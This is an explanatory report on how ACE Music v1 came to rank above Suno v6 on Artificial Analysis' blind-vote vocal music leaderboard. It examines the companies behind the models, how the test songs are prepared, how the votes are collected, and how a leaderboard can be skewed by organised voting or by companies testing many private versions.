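# Blind listening rankings that placed ACE Music v1 above Suno v6

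## The ranking, the companies and the models compared

ACE Music v1 is an AI model that turns a text description into a finished song with vocals. In November 2026 it entered the vocal-music ranking of the testing firm Artificial Analysis in first place, with 1160 points. Suno v6, the newest flagship model from the best-known company in the field, had 1144. The points come from listeners who heard two songs made from the same prompt and picked one without knowing which model had made which. ACE, the Chinese company that developed ACE Music v1, had until then earned most of its money from professional musicians, and it had no model in the ranking at the start of November.

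### What a song generator does

The user types a line or two, such as a request for a slow soul ballad about a missed train, and gets back an audio file with words, melody, voice and accompaniment. Some generators also accept lyrics the user has written. Because the file is an ordinary recording, a user who dislikes one chord usually cannot change just that chord.

ACE has published the detailed design of one of its song generators, but not the one that ranked first. *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits the work between two networks. A language model turns the prompt into a plan for the song, with its tempo, key, length, structure and lyrics. A diffusion transformer then starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the plan, until a compressed version of the recording remains. A decoder expands this into audio. The developers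 cut the number of steps from 50 to 8, after which a four-minute track took about one second to generate on an A100, a data-centre processor from Nvidia.

A track's quality is harder to compute, and the same technical report shows why people hesitate to rely on software that scores it. ACE-Step 1.5 equalled or beat Suno v5 on all five of the qualities that the SongEval program rates: coherence, musicality, memorability, clarity and naturalness. But when Gong and colleagues had people compare songs blind, their model ranked below Suno v5 and above the older Suno v4.5.

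Researchers therefore rely on listening studies, which Kim, Chi and colleagues (2025) call the "gold standard" for generated music in *Music Arena Live Evaluation for Text to Music*. They run the academic Music Arena, a public site where visitors vote between pairs of generated tracks. They built it because ordinary listening studies are expensive and follow different protocols, which makes their results hard to compare. Differences between the models also complicate comparison. *Music Arena* (2025), the full paper, notes that only some generators sing and only some accept lyrics from the user. A standing leaderboard removes part of the difficulty because every model on it goes through the same procedure.

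### Artificial Analysis and its two music boards

Artificial Analysis tests many kinds of AI models and publishes the results. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, describes it as an independent benchmarking and analysis company. The company runs a voting system for music, the Artificial Analysis Music Arena, which is separate from the academic project called Music Arena.

Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology* separates the votes into two rankings. AA-Music-Vocal v1.1 (the vocal board) covers models that generate music with sung or spoken vocals, and AA-Music-Instrumental v1.1 (the instrumental board) covers those that generate music without them. Listeners never compare a song from one group with a piece from the other, and a model can do well on one board and worse on the other. ACE ranked first only on the vocal board. On 18 November, a week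 after the vocal result, DoNews' *反超Suno，“中国黑马”登顶全球AI音乐榜*, a column on a Chinese technology site, reported that Suno v6 still led the instrumental board.

Artificial Analysis chooses which models to test based on industry significance and competitive performance, but doesn't state a threshold for either. It also takes outside suggestions, and says it accepts no payment from providers for a listing or a favourable result. First place means first among the models the firm chose to include, which are only some of the song generators that exist.

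### ACE and its products

ACE is the name that the Chinese company Timedomain (时域科技) uses for its music business. Timedomain was founded in 2018 and has worked mostly on singing synthesis, a narrower task than song generation, in which the user supplies notes and words and the software sings them. In 2019 the company released an app of virtual singers. The app reached 200,000 daily users before outside pressure forced the company to withdraw it, according to *全球AI音乐榜第一易主！中国黑马首次上榜就干翻Suno* (2026), an article from the technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). *融了4000万美金的AI音乐产品，做出的歌到底啥样？* (2026), a company profile from the Chinese outlet 硅星人, does not mention a forced withdrawal. It says the team noticed that its firmest demand came from professionals who wanted to make records faster and more cheaply. The company then moved to the desktop and built ACE Studio.

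ACE Studio is a workstation for people who already make music, and the company calls it the flagship product of Timedomain. A musician enters a melody as MIDI, the standard format for note data, adds lyrics, and hears an AI voice sing the line. The user can then adjust emotion, pitch and timing, among other things, according to the music-technology magazine Sound On Sound. According to Product Hunt's *ACE Studio 2.0* (2025), the program first launched in August 2023, and version 2.0 followed in December 2025. By then it had grown from a singing synthesiser into a general tool for writing and arranging, and it could generate a whole song from a description.

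In a July 2026 interview with the business outlet LatePost, *AI 每天生产 1000 万首新歌，Spotify 等平台最终会消亡* (祝, 2026), the founder and chief executive, Guo Jing, described Suno as the simpler product, for hobbyists who want to type a prompt and receive a song, and ACE Studio as the place where serious users shape a piece until it is their own. He put the company's income at nearly $2 million a month, from 50,000 to 60,000 paying users. The company had therefore built its business on customers who want more control than a single prompt gives, although the ranking it led was for songs made that way.

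ACE came late to song generation. Guo has said his greatest regret is not having trained a music generation model sooner, and 量子位 dates the start of that work to March 2025. Both 量子位 and DoNews say ACE took eighteen months to reach the top of the ranking, but March 2025 to November 2026 is twenty months. The March date is also uncertain, because the company released its first open song generator only two months later. Either ACE built that generator very quickly, or the date refers to the start of work on the commercial model. ACE made its own music model available to customers in December 2025.

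ACE closed a funding round of nearly 40 million dollars in September 2026. *AI音乐公司ACE完成近4000万美元新一轮融资* (2026), a 4 September notice from the business outlet Yicai (第一财经), named CCV, Shunwei Capital and Alphaist among the investors. The company planned to spend the money on model research, a larger international team and Miya, a new consumer product that turns a post or an account on X into, for instance, a song mocking its author.

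ACE Music, which shares its name with the winning model, is a separate service for the general public. Users can type a description, hum a tune, or upload a picture or video, and a second mode accepts their own lyrics, melody and chords. When 量子位's reporter tried it in November, each request returned two songs, usually within a minute. Free users could make up to ten songs a day, and a subscription at $9.90 a month allowed up to 500.

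### ACE Music v1 and the open ACE-Step models

The similar names make it easy to confuse ACE's commercial models with ACE-Step, its family of open models, which anyone can download and run. Gong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced the first of these in *ACE-Step*. It had 3.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and ComfyUI Wiki's *ACE-Step V1* credits it jointly to ACE Studio and StepFun, another Chinese AI company. Its makers later called it a proof of concept whose sound quality fell short of commercial standards. ACE-Step 1.5 followed in February 2026. It needs less than four gigabytes of graphics memory, so it runs on an ordinary gaming computer, and a user can adapt it to a personal style with a handful of songs.

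ACE Music v1 is a closed model available through the company's own service. *AI音乐赛道受资本青睐 ACE完成近4000万美元新一轮融资*, a Securities Times (证券时报) report on the funding round, distinguishes ACE's closed model from the open ACE-Step series. ACE Music v1 first writes an editable musical score, whereas ACE-Step 1.5's plan consists of song data, such as tempo and key, and compressed audio codes.

Speed is another sign that the company keeps two lines of models. In October, 硅星人 reported on an in-house model called ACEx, which took about 30 seconds on one A100 to generate a roughly four-minute song. ACE-Step 1.5 takes one or two seconds on the same processor. It is unclear whether ACE Music v1 is ACEx under a new name, though the timing would fit.

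| Name | What it is | How people get it | First release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE Studio | Workstation for musicians | Paid desktop program | August 2023 |
| ACE-Step | First open song generator | Free download, Apache 2.0 licence | May 2025 |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | Second open song generator | Free download, MIT licence | February 2026 |
| ACE Music v1 | Closed song generator, first on the vocal board | The ACE Music service | On the board by 11 November 2026 |

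Someone who downloads ACE-Step 1.5 therefore does not have the model that ranked first, and the test that placed ACE-Step 1.5 between two older Suno models is not evidence for or against ACE Music v1. In June 2026, the ACE-Step project page still sent readers to the ACE Music site to try the open model for free. By November the same site hosted the commercial service, so anyone who formed an opinion there in the spring probably heard a different model.

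### Suno v6 and the other models on the board

Suno, an American company, made songs generated from a single prompt popular after 2023, and its rivals are still usually compared with it. It released v6 on 9 September 2026. In *Introducing v6*, Shulman (2026), Suno's co-founder and chief executive, named Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe among the partners in its development. The v6 models were the first that Suno developed under partnerships with the music industry, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). Suno was still fighting lawsuits with other music companies when it released them. It still blocks users from directly requesting a song in the likeness of a known artist.

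The name v6 covers three models. Plain v6 is the flagship for paying subscribers, and Suno built it to be precise and to deliver polished results in every genre. Subscribers also get v6-wild, which is less predictable and more varied. Everyone else gets v6-mini, a faster and more efficient version. Suno announced at the same time that it would retire its older models.

A copy of Artificial Analysis' vocal board, *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, stored on 3 November lists Suno's flagship v6 first and the free v6-mini second. It does not include v6-wild, the variant Suno recommends for surprising results, which limits what a Suno subscriber can conclude from ACE's later first place. The other eleven entries are Mureka models from the Chinese company Kunlun Tech, Google's Lyria, Eleven Music from ElevenLabs, several versions of MiniMax Music, and Melodia v3.

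### How the first place became known

The 3 November copy contains no ACE model. On 11 November, the news site Decrypt reported that ACE Music v1 was in first place, so the model must have appeared on the public board between those dates. Voting may have begun earlier, because Artificial Analysis shows a model only after it has collected a minimum number of votes.

Chinese outlets covered the story within the week. 量子位 published its account on 15 November with the two scores, a listening test for readers and a history of the company, and DoNews ran its column three days later. The two accounts agree on the figures, but 量子位 treated the result as an upset, while the DoNews columnist, though enthusiastic, called the lead small and acknowledged that chance had played some part in it.

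Both pieces also overstate the upset. 量子位 wrote that no model had ever beaten Suno's newest flagship head-on on an Artificial Analysis board, and DoNews wrote that Suno had been at the top for three unbroken years. But a rival had already ranked above Suno on Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard*, which covers music without singing. An older copy of that board, from before v6 was added, lists Mureka V9 first with 1177 points and Suno V5.5, the newest Suno model on it, second with 1171. That result was close to a tie, since Artificial Analysis gave both models a possible rank of first or second.

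## Making the songs that listeners compare

Before anyone votes, Artificial Analysis generates the songs and adjusts the files so that the comparison does not come down to volume or file format. Most of the settings are listed in its methodology. Several differ from the way people use ACE Music or Suno, and the rule on lyrics affects what a vote on the vocal board measures.

### Prompts and genres

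Artificial Analysis uses a curated set of prompts covering a range of musical styles, and adds user prompts that are between 25 and 200 characters long and pass a review. Its methodology does not give the number of prompts, the share written by users, or the languages of the prompts. In *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) recommend that testers explain how they chose their prompts, because prompts the testers wrote themselves can bias the result. Including users' prompts reduces that risk, but an outsider can't tell by how much.

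Short prompts are at least typical of real use. For *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (2025), Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues collected 101,953 songs that people had published on Suno and a rival service, Udio, between May and October 2024. About 41,000 of the songs came with a written description. The median description was around 80 characters long, about the length of "A slow soul ballad about a missed train, with a female singer and a brass section". Some users wrote far more, especially on Udio, where descriptions could exceed 1,300 characters.

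A 200-character limit rules out that kind of detailed request, which the products have since come to support more fully. According to Suno's *v6 FAQ*, a v6 user can give several instructions at once and refer to existing songs, playlists, images and video in the same prompt. The test therefore shows little of how well a model follows long instructions. On the other hand, every model on the board can accept a short prompt.

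Artificial Analysis gives every prompt one genre tag, such as pop, hip-hop, electronic, classical or jazz and blues. The tags let it compute a separate ranking for each genre once there are enough votes. A single tag is a coarse label, though. Casini and colleagues counted 35,746 different style tags in their collection, and four-fifths of them appeared only once.

The language of the lyrics may matter too. Fewer than half of the Suno songs in the same collection had English lyrics. 量子位's reporter tried ACE Music and found the singing better than expected overall, but thought the Chinese songs had more room for improvement than those in other languages. That is one person's impression, and the reporter admitted to being less able to spot faults in a foreign language. Still, a ranking whose mix of languages is unknown may be unreliable for someone who wants songs in Mandarin.

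### One song per prompt, with fixed settings

For each prompt, Artificial Analysis has every model produce one track of about three minutes, or the closest length the model supports. Three minutes is long enough for a song to develop verses and return to a chorus, so listeners can judge whether it stays coherent. Modrzejewski and colleagues note that there is no accepted automatic measure of this coherence.

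Artificial Analysis also sets the seed, the number that determines a generator's random choices, to 42 wherever a provider allows it. With the same model, prompt and other settings, the same seed should normally produce the same song. Fixing the seed in advance makes the test easier to repeat and prevents a tester from trying different seeds until one produces a good song.

A shared seed can give two versions of one model the same starting point, but it does not do so for two companies' models. *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (2026) used ACE-Step to generate 30-second clips from 40 descriptions, one clip before and one after extra training, with the same seed for both clips in a pair. Because the two versions shared a design, the seed removed much of the luck from the comparison. ACE Music v1 and Suno v6 are different systems, so seed 42 does not give them a common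 starting point, and either model may have had a lucky or unlucky draw on a given prompt.

Artificial Analysis keeps each model's other settings constant throughout the test. This prevents it from tuning a model for individual prompts, but it also means that the choice of setting can affect every song. Suno v6, for instance, has an option called Max Mode, which costs more credits and which Suno recommends for songs longer than two minutes, as the test songs are. Users have to switch Max Mode on, so a test that follows the provider's defaults would probably leave it off, though Artificial Analysis does not say whether it did. Suno also offers a Variety slider that alters the user's style description before the model generates the song. Someone who uses either option may get different results from those the listeners heard.

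### Each model writes its own lyrics

For the vocal board, Artificial Analysis gives each model a prompt but no lyrics, so the model has to produce both the words and the singing. The firm says it does this to measure songwriting from start to finish.

Letting each model write its own lyrics is the simplest way to use a song generator. It also spares the testers from writing lyrics, which might suit one model's phrasing better than another's. But listeners are then judging several things at once. A song can lose because the singer sounds artificial or because the chorus is full of clichés, and the vote doesn't record which. If ACE Music v1 wrote better lyrics than Suno v6, it could have come first without singing any better.

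The lyrics may come from a different part of the system than the sound. Casini and colleagues describe how Suno in 2024 used a language model to turn the user's description into lyrics, which the music model then used. A company with a system like that could improve its place on the vocal board by replacing only the language model.

The rule excludes any generator that needs a person to supply the lyrics, such as the open model YuE. Ruibin Yuan, now ACE's chief scientist, led YuE's development, according to 量子位. The rule also excludes singing synthesisers, the kind of software ACE built its business on.

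The academic Music Arena instead uses a separate language model, GPT-4o, to write lyrics when a visitor's request implies a song, as a conference presentation of *Music Arena* explains. This lets generators that can't write lyrics take part, but the song a visitor hears may depend partly on GPT-4o's writing as well as on the generator being tested.

Many users want to control the lyrics. Of the 81,434 Suno songs that Casini and colleagues collected, only about a quarter (20,589) had a description from which Suno generated the lyrics. About 15% were instrumental. For most of the rest, users probably filled in the lyrics box themselves, perhaps with a chatbot's help. They also put instructions in square brackets among the lyrics, usually to mark a verse or chorus and sometimes to ask for a guitar solo or a particular chord progression.

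The figures are from 2024 and cover only published songs, so they do not show how all customers use the services today. But both ACE Music and Suno still accept a user's own lyrics. Suno v6 also lets users change a single word or rework one section of a finished song while keeping the rest, as Shulman announced at its launch. The vocal board does not test any of this. A songwriter with finished lyrics needs to know how well a model sets them to music and sings them, and a high score for complete songs is only indirect evidence of that.

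### Matching the loudness

Generators deliver files at different volumes. Artificial Analysis evens out the volumes before the vote because listeners may choose a track just because it is louder. Other researchers do the same in pairwise tests. *Automatic Audio Equalization with Semantic Embeddings* (2026), for example, matched the loudness of its samples so that listeners would respond to the balance of high and low frequencies instead of the volume.

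The evidence that people prefer louder music is mixed. *Perceived Quality of Recorded Music Processed through Compression Hearing Aids* (Croghan, 2013) compared recordings with different amounts of dynamic range compression, which reduces the difference between loud and quiet passages so that an engineer can turn up the whole track. Listeners preferred mildly compressed music when it was also louder, but this preference disappeared when Croghan equalised the loudness, although individual listeners differed.

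Inglis (2011), in *Is Loud Music Better?*, got a less clear result. He took three tracks and made copies that were 3 and 6 decibels (dB) quieter, with no other change. Eighty reviewers rated each version in a random sequence of other songs. Overall ratings did not differ by more than the normal variation. Some of the other ratings did, but in conflicting directions. On market potential, the loudest jazz version scored higher than the one 3 dB below it, while the quietest electronic version scored 13% higher than the loudest.

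Inglis's reviewers did not compare two versions directly, and a difference in volume is probably easier to notice when one track follows another. Artificial Analysis's listeners do hear tracks in pairs. Loudness would probably not decide most of their votes, because the tracks are different songs and listeners may have stronger reasons to choose one. But the top two models are close enough for a small advantage to matter, and matching the volume is easy.

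The firm measures loudness in LUFS, which stands for loudness units relative to full scale. Full scale is the highest level a digital file can store, so ordinary music has a negative value, and −9 LUFS is louder than −16. The ITU's *Algorithms to measure audio programme loudness and true-peak audio level* (2023), an international broadcasting standard, defines the calculation and calls the same unit LKFS:

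1. A filter adjusts the frequencies to allow for the acoustic effect of the listener's head and to reduce the weight of the lowest notes.
2. The meter computes the average power of the sound in overlapping blocks of 0.4 seconds, adding the channels together.
3. It discards blocks below −70, which are close to silence. It then discards blocks more than 10 dB below the level of those that remain, so a long pause does not make a song count as quiet.
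4. It averages the power of the blocks that are left and converts the result to a logarithmic scale.

Raising a song's volume by 1 dB raises its LUFS value by one unit, but the value is still an estimate of what people hear. In the ITU's original study, 97 listeners matched the loudness of 96 single-channel recordings to a reference, and a simpler version of the measure correlated very closely with their judgments, at 0.982. However, those recordings came from radio and television, and two songs with the same LUFS value can still seem slightly different in volume.

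Artificial Analysis aims for a loudness of −16 LUFS, so it turns a track at −9 LUFS down by 7 dB. It applies the same change to the whole track, which keeps a quiet verse quieter than the chorus after it.

Turning a track up is harder because its highest peaks can exceed full scale and distort. The true peak is the highest point of the continuous sound wave, which can lie between two stored samples and be higher than both. When Artificial Analysis boosts a track, it keeps the true peak at or below −1 dBTP (decibels of true peak relative to full scale). The 1 dB of room is useful because, as the ITU warns, compressing a file to a lower bit rate can raise its peaks.

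Suppose a track measures −20 LUFS and has a true peak of −3 dBTP. It needs 4 dB to reach the target, but after 2 dB its peak is already at −1. The firm stops there, and the track enters the test at −18 LUFS. For a quiet track with loudness L and true peak P, where P is below the ceiling, the boost is the smaller of two numbers:

boost = min(−16 − L, −1 − P)

A quiet track misses the target whenever its true peak is more than 15 dB above its loudness. The gap in the example is 17 dB, so the track ends up 2 dB short. This is most likely with music that has sudden loud moments in a quiet setting, as some orchestral and jazz recordings do. If such a track is paired with one that began at −9 LUFS, the listener hears the quiet track at a slightly lower volume. Artificial Analysis could remove the difference by compressing the peaks, but that would alter the music it wants people to judge.

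Compression that a generator has applied stays in the recording and may still affect the vote. Campbell, Paterson and van der Linde found that 130 listeners preferred moderate compression to none when comparing pairs of recordings with matched loudness. *Perceptual effects of dynamic range compression in popular music* compared original releases with more heavily compressed remasters and found no preference for the originals. Its listeners also answered inconsistently when they heard the same music again, so the effect may be weak. It is reasonable to let this difference count anyway, because a user who asks for a finished song receives the model's mix as well as its melody.

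### A common file format

Artificial Analysis converts every track to an MP3 file at 320 kilobits per second, with 44,100 samples per second. It also removes embedded artwork and metadata, which is text in the file that can name the company or software that made the track. Otherwise, the format or metadata might reveal which model made a song, and a provider could gain an advantage by delivering larger, less compressed files.

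Some differences in audio quality remain after the conversion. A mono track stays mono, and a poor MP3 does not regain the detail it has lost. A provider that supplies uncompressed audio loses some of its advantage, though few listeners are likely to notice at this bit rate. Someone who needs the original files for professional mixing would need to compare them separately.

### One take and the best of several

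The test uses one take of each song, but the products encourage users to choose between takes. Suno makes two songs per request, for a total of 10 credits, and ACE Music also makes two. 量子位's reporter kept the better one. Casini and colleagues found that some Suno and Udio users had published several attempts at the same song, and suspected that most unpublished songs were also such attempts.

Testing a single take shows what a user can expect from one attempt, and it avoids having to decide who should pick the best version. Modrzejewski and colleagues warn that selecting outputs by hand can bias a test. Artificial Analysis does not explain which song it uses when a service returns two, but always taking the first would avoid this problem.

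Choosing the best of several takes can still change which model scores higher. Suppose listeners rate songs out of 100 and the ratings follow a bell curve. Model A averages 60 with a standard deviation of 5, while Model B averages 58 but varies more, with a standard deviation of 10. With one take each, A leads on average. The better of two random takes averages 0.56 standard deviations above the model's mean, which puts B ahead by 63.6 to 62.8. The best of eight averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so B leads by 72.2 to 67.1.

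| Takes to choose from | Model A, average rating | Model B, average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| 2 | 62.8 | 63.6 |
| 8 | 67.1 | 72.2 |

These figures are invented, but they show why a model with varied output can suit a user willing to generate several takes, even if it loses a test of single takes. Some developers report results after selecting among takes. *YuE2* (2026), a paper on a newer song generator, includes expert comparisons of songs chosen from two takes and from eight. The effect of selection on ACE Music v1 and Suno v6 depends on how much each model's songs vary for the same prompt, which a test with one track per prompt cannot measure.

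## Collecting the blind votes

The scores on the vocal board come entirely from listeners' choices between two finished songs.

### One vote from start to finish

An evaluator gets two songs that different models made from the same prompt. Artificial Analysis hides the models' names, logos and any other identifying details until the evaluator has voted. The evaluator must listen to at least 10 seconds of each song before voting for one.

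The ten-second listening minimum covers about 6% of a three-minute song. The firm says the minimum makes votes reflect the overall audio instead of a first impression, but it is too short to guarantee that. Some songs have no singing in the first ten seconds, so an evaluator could vote on the vocal board without hearing a voice. The minimum seems to have risen from five seconds, because a May 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis' *Music Arena Leaderboard* showed a prompt to listen for five more seconds when both players were at 0:00.

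Evaluators may listen for much longer, but Artificial Analysis does not say how long they usually do. The vote counts it listed for the 13 models on 3 November add up to about 41,500, or about 20,800 votes if each one counts once for each of the two models. Requiring evaluators to hear both songs in full for every vote would take more than 2,000 hours of listening, compared with about 115 hours for ten seconds of each song.

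The public voting page of Artificial Analysis has buttons for preferring the left or right track but none for a tie, and the methodology also describes choosing one track. An evaluator who likes both songs equally therefore has to guess. Over many votes, random guesses favour neither model, but they make the difference between two models look smaller.

Each vote records one overall preference, with no separate scores for the voice, lyrics, sound quality or fit to the prompt. The firm doesn't say whether evaluators see the prompt, and they could hardly judge the fit without it.

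A preference vote can leave out much of what the listener thought. The academic Music Arena's developers published the full record of one comparison, in which a visitor had asked for a Celtic punk song about the site itself. The visitor chose a song from FUZZ 1.0, a commercial model from the company Riffusion, over one from the open model ACE-Step because the music was much better, but commented that its style "wasn't quite what I asked for". The visitor also liked ACE-Step's lyrics and called the decision close. A leaderboard that records only preferences would count this simply as a win for Riffusion.

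### Who the evaluators are

Anyone can vote in the Artificial Analysis Music Arena, but Artificial Analysis bases the scores only on votes from what it calls validated private evaluators.

This seems to be a recent change. The company's first image ranking drew on more than 45,000 preferences from an arena that invited readers to vote, according to Hugging Face's *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena*. In May 2026 Artificial Analysis still described the votes on its music leaderboard as "crowdsourced preferences". It referred to "blind user votes" on the instrumental board on 23 September, and to private evaluators on the vocal board of 3 November. The wording probably changed in October, when the firm revised the boards' statistics.

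The new wording could just be a more exact description of an existing practice, since the methodology still calls evaluators "users" in places. But the vote counts also differ. They ranged from 557 to 3,130 per model on the September instrumental board and from 3,037 to 3,337 on the November vocal board. Suno v6 had been out for less than two months by then but had about as many votes as much older models. The even counts in November suggest that the firm now assigns comparisons to a panel instead of waiting for visitors, although this compares two different boards.

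Artificial Analysis has not explained the change, and its list of changes from version 1.0 mentions only the new statistical method. Keeping out organised public voting would be a sensible reason, but that is a guess. The change matters little for ACE Music v1, which joined the board after the new description was in place, but more for comparisons with older rankings, such as the one that placed Mureka V9 narrowly above Suno V5.5, because different kinds of listeners may have decided them.

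The music methodology gives very little information about the evaluators. It does not give their number, their countries or languages, whether they have musical training, how much the firm pays them, or what they have to do to become validated. Each of these could affect the result:

- A small panel gives a few people's tastes a lot of weight. In Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm warns that its margins of error may be slightly too narrow if votes from the same evaluator are correlated.
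- An evaluator who does not understand the language of a song can't properly judge its lyrics. Other testers have built platforms around a particular audience: Zheng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *FlagEval-Arena*, aimed their comparison site for text, images and video specifically at Chinese users.
- Trained musicians may notice faults in a mix or a chord progression that casual listeners miss, and casual listeners may be closer to the audience for a finished song.
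- Evaluators who earn a fixed amount per vote have a reason to stop listening after ten seconds.

Artificial Analysis is more open about its video tests. Its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes a large pool of evaluators whom the firm screens before they see any comparison. For its text-to-video boards, about one in five comparisons is a check whose answer people strongly agree on. If an evaluator fails these checks, the firm throws out every vote from that session. For videos with sound, it asks evaluators to wear headphones, and it shows them short hints about what to look for.

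Artificial Analysis may well use some of these safeguards for music too, but it does not say so. Such checks would catch people who click at random, but they would be less useful for close pairs of good songs, where there is no agreed answer to check against.

### How the academic Music Arena collects votes

The academic Music Arena gives visitors free music in return for their votes. A visitor types a prompt, and two generators work on it at the same time. The site waits for the slower one before it plays either track, so that speed does not reveal which model made a track or influence the vote. It also hides the length of the tracks.

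Visitors must hear at least 4 seconds of each track, less than half of what Artificial Analysis requires. They can then vote that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The "both are bad" option is useful because a model can win many comparisons and still make songs nobody wants to keep. After the vote, the site names the models and offers a download of the preferred track, which gives visitors a reason to choose a track. They can also explain their choice in writing.

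The site records when a visitor plays and pauses each track, but not when they skip to a different part of it. In the Celtic punk comparison, the visitor played 22 seconds of the Riffusion song, then all 30 seconds of the ACE-Step song, then another 26 seconds of the Riffusion song. The visitor voted 82 seconds after the start, having heard about a quarter of the Riffusion song, which was over three minutes long.

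| | Artificial Analysis | Academic Music Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Private evaluators | Any visitor who consents |
| Who writes the prompts | The firm, plus reviewed user prompts | The visitor |
| Minimum listening time | 10 seconds per track | 4 seconds per track |
| Possible answers | One track or the other | A, B, tie, both bad |
| Listening behaviour | No published record | Play and pause times |
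| Data | No release mentioned | Monthly releases planned |

Visitors who write their own prompts are real users who know what they wanted, so they can judge whether a song delivers it. But *Music Arena* predicts that its visitors will be disproportionately American and enthusiastic about AI. Visitors may also ask for very different things from one week to the next. Artificial Analysis can give all models the same prompts and remove evaluators who don't take the job seriously.

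The academic project is much easier to check. Its developers publish their code and have committed to monthly releases of votes, listening times and, where licences permit, songs. Researchers can use this data to test whether people who listen briefly vote differently from those who listen longer. Outside researchers cannot run the same test on Artificial Analysis's vocal board without the firm's records.

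### Recognising a model by its sound

Hiding the names does not help if the evaluator can hear which model made a song. A model may have a typical singing voice, a recurring pattern in its lyrics or a characteristic hiss. Track length could also be a clue, since Artificial Analysis accepts the closest length a model supports and does not say whether it hides the playing time. An evaluator who votes often could learn these signs, especially if the site shows the names after every vote.

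量子位's reporter compared ACE Music v1 and Suno v6 on three pairs of songs, in math rock, K-pop and roots reggae. The reporter found ACE's voices more natural, most clearly in the K-pop song, but hesitated for a long time over some of the choices. Three pairs are too few to show whether a regular listener could tell the two models apart.

Recognizing a model does harm only if it changes the evaluator's vote, for instance because they admire an underdog or expect Suno to be better. A tester could measure recognition by asking evaluators to guess the model after each vote. Guesses no better than chance would mean the blinding worked. If evaluators guessed well, the tester could check whether their preferences shifted as they gained experience. Artificial Analysis does not report either test.

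### Judging by the opening

On the academic Music Arena, the median listening time for the first track was three times that for the second, according to a conference presentation of *Music Arena*. Perhaps visitors form an expectation from the first song and then need little time to decide whether the second is better.

When people listen only briefly, a song that starts with its chorus has an advantage over one that builds slowly, and a singer who drifts out of tune in the third minute may go unnoticed. The higher-ranked model could then be no better for someone who wants a complete song. If a tester records listening times, this problem is easy to spot, because a model that depends on strong openings will win more often among people who stop early.

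The order of the songs can also favour a model whose songs play first more often. Artificial Analysis prevents this in its image and video tests by randomly choosing which output goes on the left. It does not mention doing the same for music, though it probably does, since the step is so simple.

### Organised voting

Fans, employees or paid voters can push a model up a public leaderboard if they can recognise its output, which may not be difficult for a company that knows its own model's voices. Typical signs of such voting are a sudden burst of votes or a group of accounts that nearly always choose the same model.

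The academic Music Arena tries to detect this by linking votes from the same person. It converts each visitor's internet address into a code that stays the same between visits but does not reveal the address. Artificial Analysis avoids most of the problem by ignoring public votes, so fans of ACE or Suno can't change the vocal board by voting on the public page. An organised group would have to get its members through the firm's screening.

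### Testing many private versions

A company can also gain an advantage without influencing any voter. It submits several versions of a model under code names and publishes only the one with the highest score. Luck affects every score, so the version with the highest score also tends to be the luckiest.

The best-known evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. The academic Music Arena was modelled on it. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that by 2025 billions of dollars of investment depended on judgments based on Chatbot Arena's scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected a sample of comparisons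 from the site between January and March 2025 to find unpublished models. They counted 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

The researchers tested the effect on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of one of their models without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

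The researchers also ran a simulation, but its results are hard to use. In their summary, testing 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points, while in the main text, testing 20 raises it by only about 50. The organisers replied that these numbers depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary.

In the same reply, Arena estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would disappear as new votes came in. It also said the gap between the identical copies was due to chance, since their margins of error overlapped. This is correct, but it does not answer the criticism. A company that may publish either score will publish the higher one, so it benefits from chance even though the two copies are equally good.

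Arena had a better argument about versions that really differ. If private testing helps a company find the version people prefer, and the company releases that version, its users get a better model. Singh and colleagues warned that Chatbot Arena did not guarantee that the version released was the one tested.

The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues described it as an unstated privilege of a few companies. Arena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit versions, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

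Arena promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. It did not end private testing. Its current help page still says that providers test different numbers of versions, and that a model's score becomes public if the company releases the model and it meets the site's requirements.

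### What could apply to the vocal board

There is no evidence that ACE or Suno tested several private versions on the vocal board. Artificial Analysis does not mention such testing in its music methodology. It does rank some models before developers can buy access to them. An older copy of its *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* showed two models tied for first place. One was marked as having no API (the connection through which other software uses a model), and the other as "coming soon". The firm therefore has some way of testing models by arrangement with their makers.

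On the 3 November board, nearly every score had a margin of 18 points either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9 points from chance. By a rough calculation, a company that privately tested ten equally good versions and published the highest score would get a score about 14 points too high on average. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because part of the uncertainty comes from the other models' scores and would affect all ten versions alike. Arena's estimate is lower still, at 11 points for 50 tests. ACE led by only 16 points, so even an 11-point bias would be important. New votes after the model's release would reduce the bias, and Suno could have gained from the same practice.

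*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that some companies received far more Chatbot Arena data than others, with Google and OpenAI each receiving about a fifth. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of this data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human votes. The result still supports a broader warning in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that models can become too closely fitted to the formats and subjects popular on a leaderboard.

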